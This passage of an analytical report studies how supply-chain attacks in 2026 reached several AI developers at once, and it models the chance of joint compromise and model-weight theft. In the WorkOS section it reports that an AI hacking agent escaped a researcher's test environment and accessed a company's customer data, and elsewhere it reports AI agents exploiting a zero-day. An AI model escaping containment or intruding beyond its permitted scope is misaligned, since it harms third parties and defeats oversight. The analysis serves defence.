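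OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that attackers had reached user data, compromised its systems or changed its software. The statement covers only OpenAI, so it does not show whether the malicious version ran at other AI developers.

The workflow had two weaknesses. It referred to a component by a label that could later point to different code, and it had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks packages published too recently. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in minimum release ages more widely, along with better protection for credentials and software that checks where packages come from. When the worm arrived, the two infected devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI said those settings would have prevented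 the download.

The waiting period was probably the most important of these controls. Software that checks only a package's origin might have accepted the malicious TanStack versions, because their origin records were valid. A waiting period would have worked because other people found the malware quickly. The table shows how long malicious versions stayed available in the other cases with a reported time.

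| Malicious release | Approximate time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | 40 minutes |
| Mistral's packages on npm and PyPI, May 2026 | 3 hours each |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| LiteLLM container images, October 2026 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

A company that waited one day before installing any new version would have avoided all of these. The delay can work even if no other company is compromised first, because security firms scan new packages automatically. However, it postpones urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions for them. It also would not have stopped the SolarWinds back door, which stayed in genuine updates for months.

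These two incidents are also a reason not to treat one firm's intrusions as independent over time, because the same missing setting contributed to both. If OpenAI had finished the rollout in April, its risk in May would have been lower, and so would the chance of the worm entering both OpenAI and Mistral.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM potentially affected more of the leading AI developers than the TanStack worm did, but mostly through a supplier. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI models from many companies. A group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. It then used the credentials it obtained to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and keys from any computer that ran them. VentureBeat reports that these versions were downloaded nearly 47,000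 times in about 40 minutes, and dates the incident to 24–27 March. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says they were published on 27 March.

One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in one six-month period came from developers of foundation models, according to financial documents described by Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Google DeepMind was also among its top customers.

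Mercor's clients worried mainly that the breach might expose their training methods. The datasets a developer commissions can reveal which skills it wants its models to learn and how it judges their answers. WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) that Meta had stopped its projects with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but was investigating how the breach might have exposed its training data, and said the breach did not affect its users' data. Bindley (2026) reported in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* that a Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and Anthropic declined to comment.

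It is still unclear how much the clients lost. The widely reported figure of four terabytes comes from court filings and from the hackers, who were trying to sell the data and so had a reason to exaggerate. By their account, most of it was video interviews and identity documents, and nearly a terabyte was Mercor's source code. VentureBeat states that the stolen data included references to Meta's training methods, but WIRED wrote that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

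Mercor has the opposite incentive. When it finished its investigation in June, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It also said the breach affected the sensitive information of only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. This is consistent with The Next Web's report that the breach may have exposed more than 40,000 people, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

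Mercor shared its detailed findings with each customer privately, so outsiders cannot check whether one developer lost far more than another. Mercor also said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review. Perhaps Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab, or one of the accounts is wrong.

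None of these accounts describes the attackers moving from Mercor into a client's own network. For the intrusion correlation, Mercor is therefore the confirmed victim, and no AI developers count as entered through it. The same breach might count as three or four developers in an estimate of how many could lose confidential information in one event.

### Exposure estimates and the second LiteLLM attack

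AI developers could also have installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM directly. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). The organisations potentially affected included Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. CloudSEK said the figures were reconstructed estimates of exposure and still needed independent verification.

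The estimate of 430,000 pipelines is about nine times the reported number of downloads. Both numbers could be right, because a company can download a package once and then copy it to many pipelines. But the estimate may also include pipelines that could have installed the malicious versions but did not. Until investigators confirm more cases, the 2,500 organisations are better described as exposed than as compromised, like most organisations that received the SolarWinds back door.

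In October 2026, an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a master key that LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published in May. The key gave access to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff had removed the file but had not revoked the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) recounts how the attacker entered the system on 10 October and found a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then collected two engineers' tokens, using one to request a new release and the other to approve it.

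Approval normally required an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but staff had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster. The rule might not have stopped the attacker, who had enough access to remove it.

The malicious version appeared on 21 October and received about 49,000 downloads, according to the security company Wiz. The March versions received almost as many in less than half the time. More users may have begun to delay updates, although the time of day could also explain the difference.

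Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials, a common way to use AI services at someone else's expense. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker also focused on keys for AI services. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that, five days after the release, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The attack is therefore evidence that AI developers may share an exposure, but not that anyone compromised them together.

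The number of campaigns behind these attacks is also unclear. Wiz attributed the TanStack worm to TeamPCP with high confidence, and the March LiteLLM attack is also attributed to that group. If the attackers used credentials from one operation in the other, an analyst could reasonably count them as one campaign that reached OpenAI twice, first through its data at Mercor and then through its own devices. Nobody had publicly identified the October attacker when LiteLLM published its account.

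### WorkOS and other misleading cases

WorkOS provides login services to other companies. *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026) reports in its headline that WorkOS, which "guards the entrance" for OpenAI and Anthropic, let in a hacker. An intruder who controlled a login service might be able to enter many customers' accounts at once, which would make such a service a more dangerous shared supplier than a data contractor.

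On 2 November, WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) disclosed unauthorised access to an internal sales tool. The exposed data included contact details, account histories and extracts from customers' conversations with WorkOS staff. WorkOS found no evidence of access to its production services or the data they hold. It did not name the affected customers, so even the exposure of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contact details is unconfirmed.

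Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) instead attributed the access to an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher had been running cybersecurity evaluations with ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, and contacted WorkOS after the company's first announcement. An outside forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against WorkOS's logs. The agent had found a tool that was mistakenly exposed to the internet and guessed a weak password-like credential. The researcher confirmed that they had deleted the data and had not shared it with anyone.

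This was an intrusion at WorkOS, not a campaign against AI developers. Anyone compiling a database from the first reports would record a hacker, a shared supplier and two AI companies, and could easily count the incident as such a campaign.

The headline of Poireault (2026), *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, has the same problem. It names three AI developers, but the October 2026 breach at OpenCode, a coding tool, put their customers' access keys at risk. Someone who steals such a key can run a model at the customer's expense, but the key does not give them access to the developer's network.

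VentureBeat counted four incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 50 days: the Mercor breach, the TanStack worm, a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that a security researcher found and reported, and Anthropic's accidental publication of 513,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. All four may be relevant to how well these companies protect their software, but the last two were not attacks, so they are not evidence about whether attackers tend to compromise several AI developers at once.

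### Older attacks on several technology companies

Campaigns reached several leading technology companies at once long before today's AI laboratories existed. In January 2010, Google announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December 2009, that the attackers had stolen some of its intellectual property, and that they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. The same day, Adobe disclosed an attack on its own network. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora.

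The Aurora attackers used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched. McAfee found that they had looked for the systems where companies store source code. The New York Times later reported that they had taken code from the program that controlled logins to Google's services. Aurora thus got further into its victims' systems than any intrusion OpenAI or Mistral has confirmed, and its targets seem to have been chosen far more deliberately than the TanStack worm's victims.

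In early 2013, attackers hid malicious code in a web forum for iPhone app developers. The code exploited an unpatched flaw in Java, so visitors could become infected by opening the site. Facebook reported that its infected laptops had all available updates and current antivirus software. Apple and Microsoft disclosed similar infections within a week of Facebook. Two weeks before Facebook's disclosure, Twitter had announced a breach that may have exposed limited information on about 250,000 users. Most reports attribute that breach to the same attackers.

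The choice of forum explains why these particular companies were hit together. Unlike most organisations that ran Java, they all employed people who wrote iPhone apps. An attacker who wanted to break into several AI developers could similarly choose a tool or website that their staff use. Market share would then be a poor guide to the danger, because a small supplier used by every AI laboratory could be more useful to that attacker than a product found in most offices.

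The 2013 attack also shows why early statements may be incomplete. Microsoft said at the time that the attackers had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence they had affected customer data. In 2017, five former employees told Reuters that the attackers had also entered Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in its software, which could help attackers break into customers' systems. The former employees said Microsoft had looked for signs that attackers had used the stolen information in other breaches and found none.

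### Confirmed depth and uneven disclosure

The table separates confirmed access from possible exposure. It includes WorkOS for comparison, although that incident was not a campaign.

| Campaign or incident | Shared dependency | Developers affected | Deepest access confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009–10 | Internet Explorer | Google, Adobe and others | Theft of Google's intellectual property |
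| Developer-forum attack, 2013 | A web forum and Java | Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and probably Twitter | Employees' computers, and a database of flaws at Microsoft according to Reuters |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, through Mercor | Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Mercor's clients | Mercor's systems, with no confirmed entry to a developer |
| Axios, March 2026 | Axios | OpenAI | Malware ran in an app-signing workflow |
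| TanStack, May 2026 | TanStack packages | OpenAI and Mistral | Credentials taken from OpenAI's code repositories, and infected packages published under Mistral's name |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | LiteLLM | None confirmed | LiteLLM's own repositories and release system |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | A login provider | OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported clients | WorkOS's sales and support data |

None of the 2026 cases includes a confirmed theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. To steal weights from two or more developers, attackers would have to go much further than the TanStack worm did. At each company, they would have to move from an employee's device to the systems that store the weights, then copy very large files without anyone stopping them. Whether success at one company makes success at another more likely depends on how similar their internal defences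 are, and the public cases don't show this.

Attackers can clearly reach several AI developers through the same software, and in May 2026 they entered two of them almost simultaneously. But one confirmed case is far too few to estimate how often this happens.

The number of confirmed cases also depends on which companies had to disclose their incidents. OpenAI had to tell Mac users to update their apps after both of its incidents, and Mistral had to warn customers about infected packages. A developer that lost only internal passwords would have no comparable reason to announce it, and breach notification laws mostly concern personal data. The worm could therefore have entered a third or fourth AI developer without the public learning of it.

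OpenAI appears repeatedly in the table, but this is weak evidence that it is easier to compromise than its competitors, because it published detailed accounts of both incidents, including its own mistakes, while Anthropic declined to comment on the Mercor breach. An analyst who assumed that silent developers had no intrusions would underestimate the number of developers compromised and could also get the intrusion correlation wrong. If only one of two victims discloses, a joint compromise looks like a single intrusion.

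## Calculating the chance that several AI developers are compromised together

A calculation with invented inputs can show which assumptions matter most for the chance that attackers compromise several AI developers in the same year. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each has a 10% chance per year of a serious compromise, such as the theft of its model weights.

### Five developers and one shared campaign

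If compromises are independent, the chance that all five developers avoid compromise in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 41%. The chance that exactly three are compromised is 0.81%, exactly four 0.045%, and all five 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that three or more are compromised is therefore about 0.9%.

Now add a shared campaign. It has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and if it occurs, it compromises each developer with a 50% chance. That gives each developer a 5% risk from the campaign. To keep the total at 10%, the developer's own risk q, from everything else, must satisfy

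(1 − q)(1 − 0.05) = 0.9

which makes q 5.26%.

In a year with a campaign, a developer avoids compromise only if the campaign and all other attacks against it fail. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.9474, or 47.4%, so its risk of compromise is 52.6%. In a year without a campaign, the risk is 5.26%. Within each kind of year, developers are compromised independently of one another, so the same binomial calculation applies to both.

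| Developers compromised | Year with a campaign | Year without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97.6% | 23.7% | 31% |
| Three or more | 54.9% | 0.13% | 5.6% |
| All five | 4.0% | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.40% |

The last column is 10% of the first plus 90% of the second. For three or more developers, that is 5.49% + 0.12%, so nearly all of the risk comes from campaign years.

The chance that two given developers are both compromised is 0.1 × 0.526² + 0.9 × 0.0526², or 3.0%. If compromises were independent, it would be 1%. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p), which is 9%, gives an intrusion correlation of 0.22. If one developer has been compromised, the chance that any other is compromised rises from 10% to 30%.

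A beta-binomial model with the same mean and correlation is a useful check because it has no campaigns, only a risk that varies smoothly from year to year. Its parameters are a = 0.346 and b = 3.111. The last column of the next table shows a rarer kind of campaign (2.4% a year) that always compromises all five developers. If each developer's own risk is 7.8%, this also gives a mean of 10% and a correlation of 0.22.

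| Developers compromised | Independent | Campaign with 50% success | Beta-binomial | Rare campaign that hits all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 31% | 30% | 35% |
| Two or more | 8.1% | 10.7% | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.40% | 0.39% | 2.4% |

The beta-binomial agrees closely with the original campaign model, except on the chance that two or more developers are compromised. The rare campaign has exactly the same mean and correlation, but it makes a compromise of all five developers six times as likely. The agreement between the middle columns is therefore partly luck, and anyone who cares about the worst case needs to estimate how many developers a campaign would reach.

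### The campaign's success rate

The 50% success rate is the least certain input. The next table shows results for a range of success rates, with the campaign's yearly chance fixed at 10%. Each developer's own risk changes so that its total risk stays at 10%.

| Campaign's success rate | Own risk | Intrusion correlation | At least one | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
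| 10% | 9.1% | 0.01 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 0.05 | 38% | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.22 | 31% | 5.6% | 0.40% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 0.53 | 22% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A campaign with a 10% chance of succeeding at each developer barely changes the chance that several are compromised together. As that success rate rises from 25% to 75%, the chance of three or more compromises increases about fourfold, and the chance that all five developers are compromised increases about ninetyfold.

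The campaigns with known success rates are near the low end. Hafnium compromised about 21% of its US targets in the Exchange campaign, and the SolarWinds attackers exploited under 0.6% of the exposed customers. Neither rate applies directly to AI developers, which probably have better defences than most Exchange users but are far more interesting to an intelligence service than most SolarWinds customers.

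### Whether a second theft adds harm

The expected number of compromised developers is 0.5 a year in every row of both tables. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one developer is compromised, but more likely that many are. Whether that is good or bad depends on how the harm grows with the number of victims.

If the danger is that a hostile state or criminal group obtains one highly capable model, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one compromise. The leading models can do many of the same things, so the first theft might cause nearly all the damage. Correlation reduces this risk, because the chance of at least one compromise falls from 41% to 31% when developers face the same campaign.

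If each theft adds the same harm, correlation does not change the expected total. Harm could add up in roughly this way if the main loss is commercial, since each developer loses its own investment.

The harm could also grow faster than the number of victims. Customers can switch to a competitor if attackers tamper with one developer's models, but not if attackers tamper with the models of all five. Several simultaneous compromises would also strain the few specialist firms and government teams that investigate such attacks. If harm grows with the square of the number of victims, so that two compromises are four times as bad as one, the shared campaign raises the expected harm by 58%. If serious harm begins only at three victims, the campaign raises the expected harm more than sixfold.

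Most discussion of stolen weights concerns the first kind of harm, for which the relevant measure is the chance of at least one theft. The chance that several developers are compromised together matters more for sabotage.

### What a record without thefts can prove

There is no publicly known case of intruders stealing the weights of a leading model from its developer. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the record is short, and correlation between compromises at different developers makes it weaker.

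Suppose we observe five developers for four years, or 20 developer-years, and see no thefts. If thefts are independent and occur at a rate of λ a year per developer, the chance of seeing none is exp(−20λ). This falls to 5% when 20λ is about 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.15 a year per developer.

If every theft instead comes from an event that hits all five developers, the records of the other four add no information. The data then cover only four independent years, the chance of no thefts is exp(−4λ), and the bound on λ rises to 0.75 a year. The two bounds correspond to yearly chances of at least one theft of 14% and 53%.

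Partial sharing has a smaller effect. The bound is 0.16 if events that hit every developer make up a tenth of each developer's risk, and 0.25 if they make up half. The extreme case is probably too pessimistic, but even the independent bound does not rule out the 10% risk in the example. At that risk, four clean years would occur about 12% of the time if developers were independent and 23% of the time with the shared campaign. Ruling out that risk at the same standard would take almost six clean years if developers were independent, and more than 28 if all the risk were shared.

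These figures all assume that every theft becomes known. If only half do, the independent bound doubles to 0.30. In the fully shared case, the effect depends on whether the victims detect the thefts independently. If each of the five victims has its own 50% chance of detecting and disclosing the theft, at least one almost certainly will, and the bound rises only from 0.75 to 0.77. If the attackers' method instead escapes all five half of the time, the bound doubles to 1.5.

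The record also includes one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model leaking beyond recall, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. They involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither was an intrusion at the developer, since Meta had already given its model to outside researchers and an employee of a customer with early access leaked Mistral's. Both still count if the concern is weights getting out by any route. If both developers are among the five, the independent bound becomes 0.24 with one leak and 0.31 with two.

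Even the correct bound applies to the average rate over the past four years. Models have become much more valuable to steal in that time, and developers have changed their defences, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

### From ordinary breaches to stolen weights

Nearly all the evidence on clustering comes from ordinary breaches, in which attackers took personal data, passwords or anything else they could sell. Stealing model weights is a different task, and it is unclear how much of the clustering applies to it.

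There are good reasons to expect AI developers to share much of their intrusion risk. They use many of the same open-source packages, as the TanStack worm showed, and some of the same contractors. Developers and their suppliers also use machine learning tools that most companies don't. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers first exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers who exploited one of these products, Langflow, collected passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and tried to move further into the network.

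Developers may also face the same attackers. Few groups could steal a frontier model, and those that could would probably be interested in several. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not feasible to protect models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. If that is still true, the main uncertainty is whether such an attacker decides to act, and that decision affects every developer at once.

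However, a worm that infects a laptop is still several steps away from the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. Only three are in its supply chain category, covering services and equipment, code, and vendors with access to information. A few others could also affect several developers, such as a flaw in common machine learning software or a back door in a login product. But 12 of the 38 involve gaining physical access or recruiting, pressuring or placing insiders, which attackers would mostly have to do separately at each company. These counts are only a rough guide because they don't measure how often attackers would use each method.

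RAND also rated how feasible each method was for different attackers. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attackers closer to the weights, even if they needed other methods to reach them. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. Many of the supply chain compromises in public records may have achieved no more than that.

The effect of these extra steps depends on whether they succeed or fail together. Suppose the 10% in the example is only the chance that intruders get into a developer's internal network, and that one in ten of these intrusions ends with stolen weights. Each developer's yearly risk of theft is then 1%.

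| Steps after the first entry | Correlation of thefts | Weights stolen from three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed or fail separately at each developer | 0.02 | 0.014% a year |
| Succeed everywhere in one year in ten, otherwise nowhere | 0.29 | 0.56% a year |

If the developers' internal defences fail separately, the correlation drops from 0.22 to 0.02, but the chance of three or more thefts is still about 14 times what it would be with no shared campaign. If the defences fail together, the correlation rises above its original value, and the chance of three or more thefts is about 40 times higher again. The defences might fail together if every developer protected its weights with the same security product and attackers found a way through it.

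The number of victims should also be limited because skilled people have to do the follow-up. The SolarWinds attackers left most of their possible victims alone, and a group that needs only one model could stop after its first success. But an intelligence service choosing a handful of targets from a long list of exposed companies might well choose all the AI developers on it. Selective follow-up would then lower the average number of victims per campaign but raise the correlation between compromises of AI developers.

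Another obstacle is that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, which RAND expected to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Copying that much data takes more than a few seconds, so a developer that notices the theft can warn the others while it is still under way.

Ordinary breaches are a reasonable guide to how correlated first entries at AI developers are. For theft of weights, they are good evidence that thefts at different developers are not completely independent, but very weak evidence of how strong the correlation is.

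### AI-assisted vulnerability discovery

AI models can now find software flaws in large numbers, which could make shared campaigns more frequent, larger, or both. The number of flaws that attackers have exploited is a better indicator of this change than the number that researchers have disclosed, and the two numbers grew at very different rates in 2026.

Several organisations track both. Garrity's figures come from the security company VulnCheck. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network equipment company Cisco. Talos used the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026)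 gives the Google report's numbers in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

| Figures from | Comparison | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 with the 2025 average | More than doubled between January and August | Up 71%, from 10.5 to 18 a month |

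The organisations use different lists and periods, which may explain much of the spread in the last column. Exploitation also appears to have sped up during the year. Cisco Talos (2026) found that the number of exploited flaws was roughly in line with 2025 in the first quarter, then reported growth of 13% by the middle of the year and 37% in October.

Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, matter most for a well-defended company because it can't stop them by patching faster. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group had tracked 90 in all of 2025, so attackers used about as many in eight months as in the whole previous year. If these counts are overdispersed, with an index of 2, chance could still just about explain this increase, but not the rise from 10.5 to 18 in exploited flaws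 of all kinds.

Most of the newly disclosed flaws do not seem to interest attackers. Microsoft published 1,415 vulnerability advisories in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of those flaws. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. He concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence. But people who report flaws mostly want them fixed, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI will not report it, so the 1.3% figure is weak evidence of what attackers can do with the same tools.

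Attackers have begun to use AI to develop and carry out zero-day exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Google had found the first known zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it for mass exploitation. Mistakes in their implementation probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the tool's developers have since fixed the flaw. In November, The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) described AI agents using a zero-day to take full control of a system through MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. These cases are evidence that AI can produce the starting point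 for a campaign, but neither report shows that there were many victims.

Counts of exploited flaws don't measure the size of campaigns. One flaw can lead to a single intrusion or to thousands, and the Drift attackers needed only stolen tokens. There are indirect reasons to expect larger campaigns, because a faster attacker will find more of its targets unpatched. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall may reflect the larger number of recent flaws available to exploit, since about 200 came under attack within a month of publication, as in earlier years. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fix only 26% of the entries on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

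More frequent campaigns and larger ones have different effects on the five developers. In the next table, the developers' own risk stays at 5.26%.

| Change to the shared campaign | Each developer's risk | At least one | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 31% | 5.6% | 0.40% |
| Twice as likely each year | 14.7% | 38% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Success rate doubles to 100% | 14.7% | 31% | 10% | 10% |

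Both changes add the same amount to each developer's risk. But all five developers are about 12 times as likely to be compromised together when campaigns become more successful as when they become more frequent.

The 2026 data give a rough idea of the first effect. If campaigns capable of compromising AI developers increased in proportion to exploited flaws, the yearly chance of such a campaign would rise from 10% to between 11% and 17%. The chance of three or more compromises would then be between 6.2% and 9.5%. This increase is meaningful, but smaller than the effect of not knowing the campaign's success rate.

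It may also be temporary. Cisco Talos expects the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code. If developers of common packages fix those flaws quickly, shared campaigns could eventually become rarer than before. Even then, attackers who use AI agents to do the slow work inside a network would keep their advantage, which would mainly affect the success rate.

### Which defences reduce the correlation

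Two defences can reduce a developer's own risk by nearly the same amount but have very different effects on the chance of a joint compromise. The next table shows the effect of halving each part of the original example in turn.

| Change | Each developer's risk | Intrusion correlation | At least one | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.22 | 31% | 5.6% |
| Halve every developer's own risk | 7.5% | 0.31 | 21% | 5.3% |
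| Halve the campaign's yearly chance | 7.6% | 0.15 | 27% | 2.9% |
| Halve the campaign's success rate | 7.6% | 0.07 | 30% | 1.6% |

Background checks, guards and programmes to detect disloyal employees mostly reduce the risk specific to each developer. They do the most to prevent a first theft, but they do not remove the risk from a campaign that targets several developers. That shared risk becomes a larger part of the remaining risk, so the correlation between developers' compromises rises. The higher correlation is no reason to avoid these measures, because every figure that measures actual compromises falls.

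Better security at a shared supplier, or in a package that every developer uses, makes campaigns less frequent. Because one repair protects all five developers, it may be good value for them as a group even if no single developer would pay for it alone.

Reducing the campaign's success rate requires defences that still work after a trusted supplier has been compromised. A developer can wait before installing new versions of packages, limit what suppliers' software can reach, and isolate the systems that hold model weights. RAND's urgent priorities include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. RAND also suggests physically limiting the bandwidth between those systems and the outside world. At one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months, although a system that serves many users may need a faster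 connection. These measures also stop intruders who get in another way, so they reduce each developer's own risk as well.

Defenses work best against joint compromise if they do not all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025) make this argument about AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and only one needs to work, the chance that all fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it fails more often.

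The same applies to developers' security products. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. This should lower every developer's risk, but if all five use the same manufacturer's hardware, a flaw in it could expose all of them. That correlation would be worth accepting if the hardware is much better than the alternatives, especially if the developers' other barriers differ.

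Using different suppliers can reduce correlation without changing each developer's own risk. Suppose each developer in the example switches to its own supplier, and each supplier is as likely to cause a compromise as the shared one was. The chance of three or more compromises falls from 5.6% to 0.9%, but the chance of at least one rises from 31% to 41%. If the first theft does all the harm, the switch makes things worse. It would be much more useful against sabotage, where customers need at least one developer that attackers have not reached.

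An individual developer has little reason to switch suppliers in either case, because its own risk stays at 10% and switching costs money. Governments, customers who depend on several developers, and insurers that cover more than one have more to gain, but they would need to know which suppliers the developers share.
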